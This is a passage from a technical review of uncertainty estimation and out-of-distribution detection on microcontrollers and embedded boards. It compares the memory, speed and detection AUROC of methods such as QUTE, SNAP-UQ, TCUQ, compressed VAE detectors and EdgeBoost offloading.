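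The loss in accuracy was a poor guide to how much the confidence ranking worsened. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B lost 5.6 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of failure AUROC, while the 2-billion vision-language model lost 1.6 points of accuracy and 15 points of failure AUROC. The tasks were very different, so this comparison doesn't show that vision-language models are generally more fragile.

When memory is limited, a larger model at 4 bits may be better than a smaller one at 16 bits. Ferdous recommends this for questions about photographs, and the results from Khan and colleagues mostly support it. With its vocabulary table left at 16 bits, the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B takes about 1.4 GB, compared with 1.2 GB for the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model had higher accuracy (61.8% against 49.4%) and a higher failure AUROC (75.0% against 68.7%). Its ECE was worse (28.4% against 18.2%), but miscalibration is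 usually the easier problem to correct with labelled questions from the device's own task.

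## Tests on microcontrollers and embedded boards

A microcontroller has two kinds of memory, and a detector has to fit into both. Flash permanently stores the program and the network's weights. Working memory (RAM) holds the numbers the network computes for each input. A small board may have 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of RAM, which is too little for several of the detectors that did well in benchmark tests.

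### A memory budget

A Mahalanobis detector stores a matrix with one entry for every pair of features. With 64 features, the matrix has 4,096 entries and takes up about 16 KB at 4 bytes each. The averages for ten classes add less than 3 KB. These numbers don't change after training, so they can stay in flash. A network with 2,048 features, such as ResNet-50, would need a matrix of about 17 MB, more than 60 times the board's flash. A nearest-neighbour detector with 50,000 stored examples of 64 features would need about 13 MB.

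Engineers need to store only half of the matrix, because it is symmetric, and 8-bit numbers take a quarter of the space. The matrix for 2,048 features would still take about 2 MB. Storing only each feature's variance takes 8 KB but ignores how features vary together. A bank of 1,000 examples at 8 bits takes 64 KB, but with so few examples, more of the familiar inputs will seem far from all of them.

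The distance is quick to compute when there are few features. For 64 features and ten classes, it takes about 42,000 multiplications. Even at ten clock cycles each, a chip running at 80 MHz would finish in about 5 ms. A small image classifier took 291 ms on such a chip in tests by Ghanathe and Wilton, so computing the distance would add less than 2% to the running time. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) describes a method that reduces the computation further by calculating the distance once per recording instead of once for each of its 195 short windows, so that it adds less than 1% to the running time.

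A program can reuse RAM. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) explains that TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common program for running networks on microcontrollers, lets numbers share the same space if the network never needs them at the same time. The network therefore needs only as much RAM as its most demanding step. If one layer reads 20 KB and writes 40 KB, the network needs 60 KB, even if every other layer needs only 10 KB.

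An ensemble that runs its networks one after another needs enough flash to store all of them but only enough RAM to run one. The longer running time is harder to avoid. *UfM* (2026) reports that when ten networks estimated distances in photographs, the uncertainty estimate took about 90% of the running time, energy and memory. This is roughly what one would expect if nine of the ten networks are there only to estimate uncertainty.

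Some "small devices" are much less limited. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes wearable cough detectors that run a Mahalanobis check on a 30-dollar device with a memory budget of 512 MB, about 8,000 times the 64 KB of the small board. To save power, the detectors run a simple sound filter all the time and start the full network only when the filter detects a possible cough.

### QUTE: several outputs from one network

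An early-exit ensemble gets several predictions from a single network by adding outputs partway through and averaging their probabilities with those of the final output. The early outputs are less accurate because they use only part of the network. In one image classifier, simple outputs after the first and second of three stages were right on 60% and 71% of images, compared with 84% for the final output. Larger layers at the early outputs can close this gap, but they added 397,000 parameters in Ghanathe and Wilton's comparison, versus 8,200 for their own method, QUTE.

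QUTE uses early exits only during training:

1. The engineer adds several extra outputs at the end of the network and the same number of early exits along the way. Each extra output has a small layer of its own, and its partner among the early exits has a layer of the same shape.
2. Before each batch of training examples, the training program copies the early exit's layer into the matching output. The rest of the network learns to work with these borrowed weights, which keeps the outputs from all learning the same thing.
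3. For the last tenth of training, the shared part of the network stays fixed while the outputs continue to learn.
4. The engineer deletes the early exits and the original final output, which tended to be overconfident. The device averages the probabilities from the extra outputs.

The finished network needs one pass, because the extra outputs share everything except their last layers. The researchers tested it on two boards. The larger had 2 MB of flash and 512 KB of RAM, and the smaller had 256 KB and 64 KB. On the smaller board, the programs had these sizes and running times:

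| Method | Ten spoken words | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85 KB, 161 ms | 188 KB, 291 ms |
| Ensemble of two | 111 KB, 321 ms | Did not fit |
| Early-exit ensemble | 158 KB, 376 ms | Did not fit |
| QUTE | 93 KB, 173 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms |

The ordinary ensemble exceeded the board's memory by only 1.9 KB, so a slightly smaller version might have fitted, but it would still have taken about twice as long as QUTE. The early-exit ensemble was 270 KB too large, which no minor change would fix. On the speech task, the second network in the ensemble added only about 27 KB because both networks use the same program code.

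On the larger board, QUTE was 31% faster than the early-exit ensemble and 47% faster than the ordinary ensemble. The 31% is an average of 53% for speech and 9% for images. An engineer working with images would gain little speed over an early-exit ensemble, although QUTE's program was less than half the size.

Ghanathe and Wilton also measured how well each method's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones and from unfamiliar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing for the digit classifier, 25 other words for the speech classifier, and house numbers for the image classifier. The table gives AUROC in percent. G-ODIN is a version of ODIN that also changes how the network computes its confidence.

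| Method | Wrong answers: digits, words, images | Unfamiliar inputs: digits, words, images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75, 90, 84 | 7, 90, 88 |
| Ensemble | 85, 91, 86 | 78, 91, 92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 85, 90, 85 | 85, 90, 90 |
| G-ODIN | 72, 74, 83 | 40, 74, 95 |
| QUTE | 87, 91, 86 | 84, 91, 91 |

QUTE did about as well as the ensembles at detection, and its advantage is that it uses less memory and time. For spoken words, the single network was within 1 point of QUTE and both ensembles, so an engineer might need only the single network.

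G-ODIN, the only specialised OOD detector in the comparison, was the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs for the image classifier but did poorly on the two smaller networks. The researchers found it underconfident about familiar inputs and overconfident about unfamiliar ones. Another 30 rounds of training improved its result on digits by 55%, so too little training explains some of the failure. More surprisingly, the single network for digits had an AUROC of 7%, meaning it was nearly always more confident about clothing than about digits it had classified correctly. Reversing its ranking would give 93%, but an engineer who had only seen digits would have no reason to do that.

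### Noticing that accuracy has fallen

On an unattended device, a lens that has been dirty for a week matters more than a single doubtful answer. Ghanathe and Wilton therefore averaged the confidence of the latest 100 answers and raised an alarm when the average fell below a threshold. They counted an alarm as correct if accuracy over those 100 answers was more than three standard deviations below normal. If a network is usually right on 85% of inputs and its mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.6 percentage points, so accuracy would have to fall below about 74%.

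Storing the confidences takes almost no extra memory, since 100 of them at 8 bits each take 100 bytes. QUTE's area under the precision-recall curve was 63% on corrupted digits and 61% on corrupted speech, compared with 54% and 52% for a single network and 63% and 58% for the early-exit ensemble. G-ODIN did worse than the single network on both, which makes sense because fog and noise change the inputs without introducing new classes.

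Replacing QUTE's borrowed weights with temperature scaling worked poorly on digits. The median confidence on foggy digits was 0.99 with temperature scaling and 0.51 with borrowed weights. On corrupted photographs, the two versions performed almost equally well.

### Network size and overconfidence

Ghanathe and Wilton based QUTE on an observation about network size. They trained four versions of a ResNet, with one to four stages, on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean and corrupted images.

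| Stages | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Fall in confidence, fog | Fall in confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 20% | 3.4% | 28% | 30% | 7% |
| 2 | 78% | 21% | 3.2% | 25% | 24% | −1% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 3.7% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| 4 | 89% | 25% | 5.6% | 43% | 11% | 13% |

The paper concludes that smaller networks are less overconfident about corrupted images. The largest network was clearly the worst calibrated, but the other three were about equally well calibrated, and the smallest was not the best. The effect of size also differs between the last two columns. In fog, the smallest network's confidence fell the most, while under noise the larger networks became less confident than the smaller ones.

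Even the best of these networks, the three-stage one, would be dangerous without a monitor. It was right on only 27% of corrupted images, and its average confidence on them was about 0.52 if its calibration error came entirely from overconfidence.

The results also conflict with those of Minderer and colleagues, who found that larger networks in most families were better calibrated under strong corruption. Their networks were much bigger, so the effect of size may reverse somewhere between the two ranges, or it may depend on the training data.

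*EdgeBoost* (Said and Landsiedel, 2025) measured how well networks designed for phones and microcontrollers were calibrated on clean images. MobileNetV3-Small had an ECE of 14.8% on CIFAR-100, 12.6% on photographs of car models and 2.8% on ImageNet. The network was the same size in all three tests, so size alone cannot explain the difference. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, while CIFAR-100 has 50,000 and the car dataset about 8,000. A small training set is easier to memorise, which can lead to the kind of overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described.

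The MCUNet networks fit this explanation. The version with 0.75 million parameters had an ECE of 0.4% on ImageNet but was right on only 41.5% of the images. With 1.73 million parameters, accuracy rose to 68.4% and ECE to 3.7%. On CIFAR-100, however, a ResNet with only 0.28 million parameters had an ECE of 11%. A small network that an engineer retrains on a few thousand of their own images will probably be overconfident. Temperature scaling brought the ECE below 4% in every case where Said and Landsiedel applied it.

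### SNAP-UQ: predicting the next layer

SNAP-UQ looks for unusual changes between one layer and the next. Lamaakal and colleagues attach small predictors at two points in the network. Each predictor takes a compressed summary of one layer's output and predicts the next layer's output, with an expected value μ and a typical variation σ for every number. The suspicion score at that point is the average of

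((a − μ) / σ)²,

where a is the number the network actually computes. Suppose the predictor expects 2.0 with a variation of 0.5, and the network computes 3.5. The error is three times the usual variation, so this number contributes 9. Another number expected to be 1 ± 1 that turns out to be 1.5 contributes only 0.25. Foggy photographs could produce large errors even when the final confidence is high.

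The device combines the scores from both points with the network's confidence to estimate the chance of a mistake. It needs no labels in use, but the engineer must first fit the formula for this estimate on labelled examples that include corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. The estimate could be wrong if a new kind of corruption affects the layers differently from those in the examples.

The predictors are small only when the layers are small. For a layer with d numbers and a summary of r numbers, a predictor stores about 2dr + 2d values. At 8 bits per value, that is about 8 KB with d = 128 and r = 32. With d = 512 and r = 128, the largest values mentioned in the paper, it is about 132 KB, and two such predictors would fill the smaller board's memory.

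On the speech task, SNAP-UQ took 113 ms on the smaller board, compared with 240 ms for an early-exit ensemble and 200 ms for an ordinary one. It needed 118 KB of flash, compared with 320 KB and 210 KB for the ensembles. Neither ensemble fit on the board for CIFAR-10. These figures probably overstate SNAP-UQ's advantage, because it was also smaller and faster than the plain network, which needed 140 KB and took 170 ms. Adding predictors to a network cannot by itself make it smaller. According to a note on the measurements, SNAP-UQ used 8-bit numbers and merged some operations, so at least part of the gain comes from how the researchers built the program.

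Two other figures are hard to explain. The ordinary ensemble took only 18% longer than a single network, but networks run one after another should take at least twice as long, as they did in Ghanathe and Wilton's tests. The smaller board supposedly has tens of kilobytes of RAM, but one method used 104 KB on it.

SNAP-UQ had an AUROC of 90% for detecting wrong answers on digits, 94% on spoken words and 87% on images. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it scored 86%, 92% and 94%. These scores are 1 to 3 points higher than QUTE's. The scores for QUTE and the six other methods are identical to those Ghanathe and Wilton had published, even though the digit network was 99% accurate in the newer tests and about 91% accurate in the earlier ones. If Lamaakal and colleagues copied the earlier scores instead of repeating the tests, some of SNAP-UQ's lead could come from the better network.

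### TCUQ: consistency over time

The same researchers also developed a monitor for devices that receive a steady stream of inputs. *TCUQ* keeps a short history of 16 steps for images or 20 for sound and computes four signals:

- how much the class probabilities differ from those one, two and four steps earlier
- how much the features have changed
- how often the chosen class has changed
- how low the current confidence is, and how close the top two classes are

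A formula fitted in advance turns these signals into a score U between 0 and 1. The device then mixes U with the current confidence C:

r = 0.7 × U + 0.3 × (1 − C).

If U is 0.6 and C is 0.8, r is 0.48. The device withholds the answer if r is among the highest 10% of the scores it has seen so far, unless it has used up its allowance for withheld answers, which is 15% by default. A history of 16 steps takes 672 bytes, with 32 feature values and ten probabilities per step stored at 8 bits each.

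The researchers call this running threshold conformal, but the usual conformal guarantee assumes that old and new inputs are exchangeable, and fog breaks that assumption. Without labels, the threshold controls how many answers the device withholds, not how many of its answers are wrong. If fog lowers accuracy to 25%, for example, and the device withholds 15% of its answers, only 29% of the remaining answers are right, even if every withheld answer was wrong. A fixed threshold chosen on clean data could withhold far more answers in bad conditions, but an engineer would have less control over the number of interruptions.

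Consistency is also an uncertain sign of correctness. A model may misclassify a horse as a dog in every frame for an hour. Correct predictions can also change suddenly, as when a dog walks into an empty scene. How often this matters is still unclear, because the tests used image streams built from collections such as CIFAR-10, in which each photograph is unrelated to the one before. With ten equally common classes in random order, the correct class changes from one image to the next 90% of the time. A test with continuous video would be more informative.

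TCUQ's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 88% on digits, 92% on words and 87% on images. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it was 84%, 91% and 93%. QUTE was not in the comparison, but its published scores are the same or 1 to 2 points lower. On the larger board, TCUQ is probably faster than an early-exit ensemble, but the reported measurements are too inconsistent to show by how much. One passage of *TCUQ* reports that it took 43% less time on speech and 29% less on images, while another gives 27%.

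### Compressing an autoencoder detector

An autoencoder can watch for unfamiliar inputs separately from the network that makes decisions. Its first half, the encoder, reduces an image to a few numbers, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each of these numbers by a mean m and a spread s, and training pushes them towards 0 and 1. An engineer can then discard the decoder and use

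½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

as a measure of unfamiliarity. The result is 0 when m is 0 and s is 1, and 2 when m rises to 2.

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, tested two detectors on a small robot car with a Jetson Nano board and 2 GB of RAM. The first was trained in low and medium light and had to recognise unusually bright light. Before compression, it had about 17 million parameters, took up 67 MB and had an AUROC of 85.2%.

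| Version | Size | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | About 18 MB | AUROC slightly above the original with quantization-aware training |
| Distilled, one fully connected layer removed | 27 MB | AUROC higher than the smaller student's |
| Distilled, one convolutional layer removed | 1.6 MB | AUROC lower than the larger student's |

Pruning worked until it had removed about half the weights, and then the AUROC dropped sharply. The drop came before the autoencoder became noticeably worse at rebuilding images, so reconstruction error would have been a poor warning of it.

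Bansal and colleagues' main result is a 38% shorter running time with an AUROC 1% below the original. It is unclear what the 38% refers to, because they list times only for the quantized versions. The slowest of these, which recalculated its quantization range for each input, took 90 ms. The fastest, which used a range fixed in advance, took 56 ms, which is also 38% less.

The second detector looked for unusual movement between video frames, in this case artificial rain and snow. To compress it, the researchers set the smallest half of the weights to zero, found the layer with the most zeros, removed that layer and trained the smaller network. They repeated this until detection became too poor. The final versions were 20% faster on the graphics processor and 28% faster on the main processor, with an AUROC within 5% of the original.

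Compression can distort the scores without harming detection if unfamiliar images still score higher than familiar ones. For example, if a familiar image scores 2 and an unfamiliar one scores 5, adding 3 to both keeps them in the same order. At 90% pruning, detection failed because almost every weight was zero and all images received similar scores.

The design method needs some unfamiliar images to decide when to stop, so it can show that a compressed detector still recognises rain, but not that it would recognise smoke. These detectors are also too large for a small microcontroller. Even the 1.6 MB version would take about 0.4 MB at 8 bits.

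### Sending doubtful inputs to a larger network

A connected device can handle easy inputs itself and send the rest to a server. EdgeBoost, by Said and Landsiedel, applies temperature scaling to the device's small network, then sends an input to the server if the network's two highest probabilities differ by no more than a threshold.

On CIFAR-100, the small network classified 75% of images correctly and the large one 90%. EdgeBoost matched the large network's accuracy by sending it 45% of the images. It had to send 73% for ImageNet and 80% for the car-model dataset. Sending fewer images still gave most of the gain. On the car-model dataset, sending 21% raised accuracy from 57% to 69%.

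Overconfidence and underconfidence can both cause problems. On CIFAR-100, the uncalibrated network was right only about half the time when its confidence was about 0.9, so about half the answers a device accepted at that confidence would be wrong. An underconfident network wastes bandwidth. If a device sends every image with a confidence below 0.9, and 3,000 images a day get a confidence of 0.8 even though the network classifies 95% of them correctly, the device would send 300 MB a day, at 100 KB per image, to correct at most 150 mistakes.

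Said and Landsiedel also tested the small network alone, letting it withhold doubtful answers. At a threshold of 0.3, the calibrated network withheld answers for 25% of CIFAR-100 images and was right on 86% of the rest. The uncalibrated network withheld 11% and was right on 78% of the rest. This comparison favours calibration because the calibrated network withheld 14 more answers per 100 images, of which about 9 would have been wrong and 5 right. A higher threshold would probably have given the uncalibrated network similar results, since temperature scaling hardly changes how the answers rank by confidence. The main benefit of calibration is that it lets an engineer choose a sensible threshold in advance.

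Another option is to train a separate small network, called a router, to decide which inputs to send to the server. When 30% of ImageNet images were sent, accuracy was 76.8% with a router, 76.6% with EdgeBoost and 74.9% with a threshold on uncalibrated entropy. The router's lead over EdgeBoost seems too small to justify the extra memory a router needs on a device with little to spare.

Offloading also affects speed. If a share s of inputs goes to the server, the average time is

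t_device + s × (t_network + t_server).

Trying the small network first would take an average of 123.8 ms per image, compared with 148 ms for sending everything, if the phone takes 15.8 ms, the network connection 50 ms and the server 98 ms, and 73% of images are sent. These times come from published figures and an assumed connection, not from a working system. On a slow chip, trying the small network first would take longer than sending everything. The smaller board in the QUTE tests took 298 ms for one image, which already exceeds the 148 ms. Using the small network first could still reduce data use, keep most images private and work when the connection fails.

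A larger network helps with difficult inputs, but not necessarily with unfamiliar ones. If neither the device's network nor the server's has a class for horses, both will misclassify a horse. Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*, send flagged inputs to a human expert instead. The device uses ODIN to collect suspicious images, the expert labels them in the cloud, and the device later receives a retrained network. They also tried a second trigger, which compares the network's answers with what the user does, such as braking when the network's output gives no reason to. This takes less computation than ODIN but requires an attentive user.

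### How far to trust the device measurements

Running times from different studies are hard to compare, even for similar networks. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports 153 ms for a small MobileNetV2 on a chip where an earlier study measured 26.1 seconds. After adjusting for image size, the earlier time is still about 96 times as long. The earlier study does not report which code it used for the basic operations, and slow general-purpose code could account for much of the gap. A monitor that appears 30% faster than one in another paper may therefore just have more efficient code.

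Energy figures can also mean different things. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* multiplies the running time by the power listed on the chip's datasheet, about 75 milliwatts, so doubling the running time always doubles the energy figure. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (2026) measures only the current that the processor cores draw above their idle level. Neither figure is enough to predict battery life, because a real device also powers a sensor and perhaps a radio.

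The test data are far simpler than the data in most real uses. QUTE, SNAP-UQ and TCUQ all rely on handwritten digits, spoken words and small photographs, with fog and noise added by software. Software can apply the same fog to every image, whereas a real lens may fog unevenly and let in less light. These three methods and EdgeBoost were also tested by the groups that developed them. Another group should repeat the work, given the problems in the SNAP-UQ and TCUQ measurements.

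Tests made for a particular use can be narrow too. Iqbal's *A TinyML-enabled approach to embed Machine Learning in Avionics Control Systems* presents detectors that check an input after each layer and stop the network as soon as the input looks unfamiliar, which saves computation on inputs the device should reject. In the aircraft test, a laptop sent 1,438 flight-simulator images, each 32 pixels wide, to an Arduino board. Close aircraft counted as familiar and distant ones as unfamiliar. The correct label for both is "aircraft", so the test measures whether a detector can tell distant aircraft from close ones, not whether it would detect a drone or a flock of birds.
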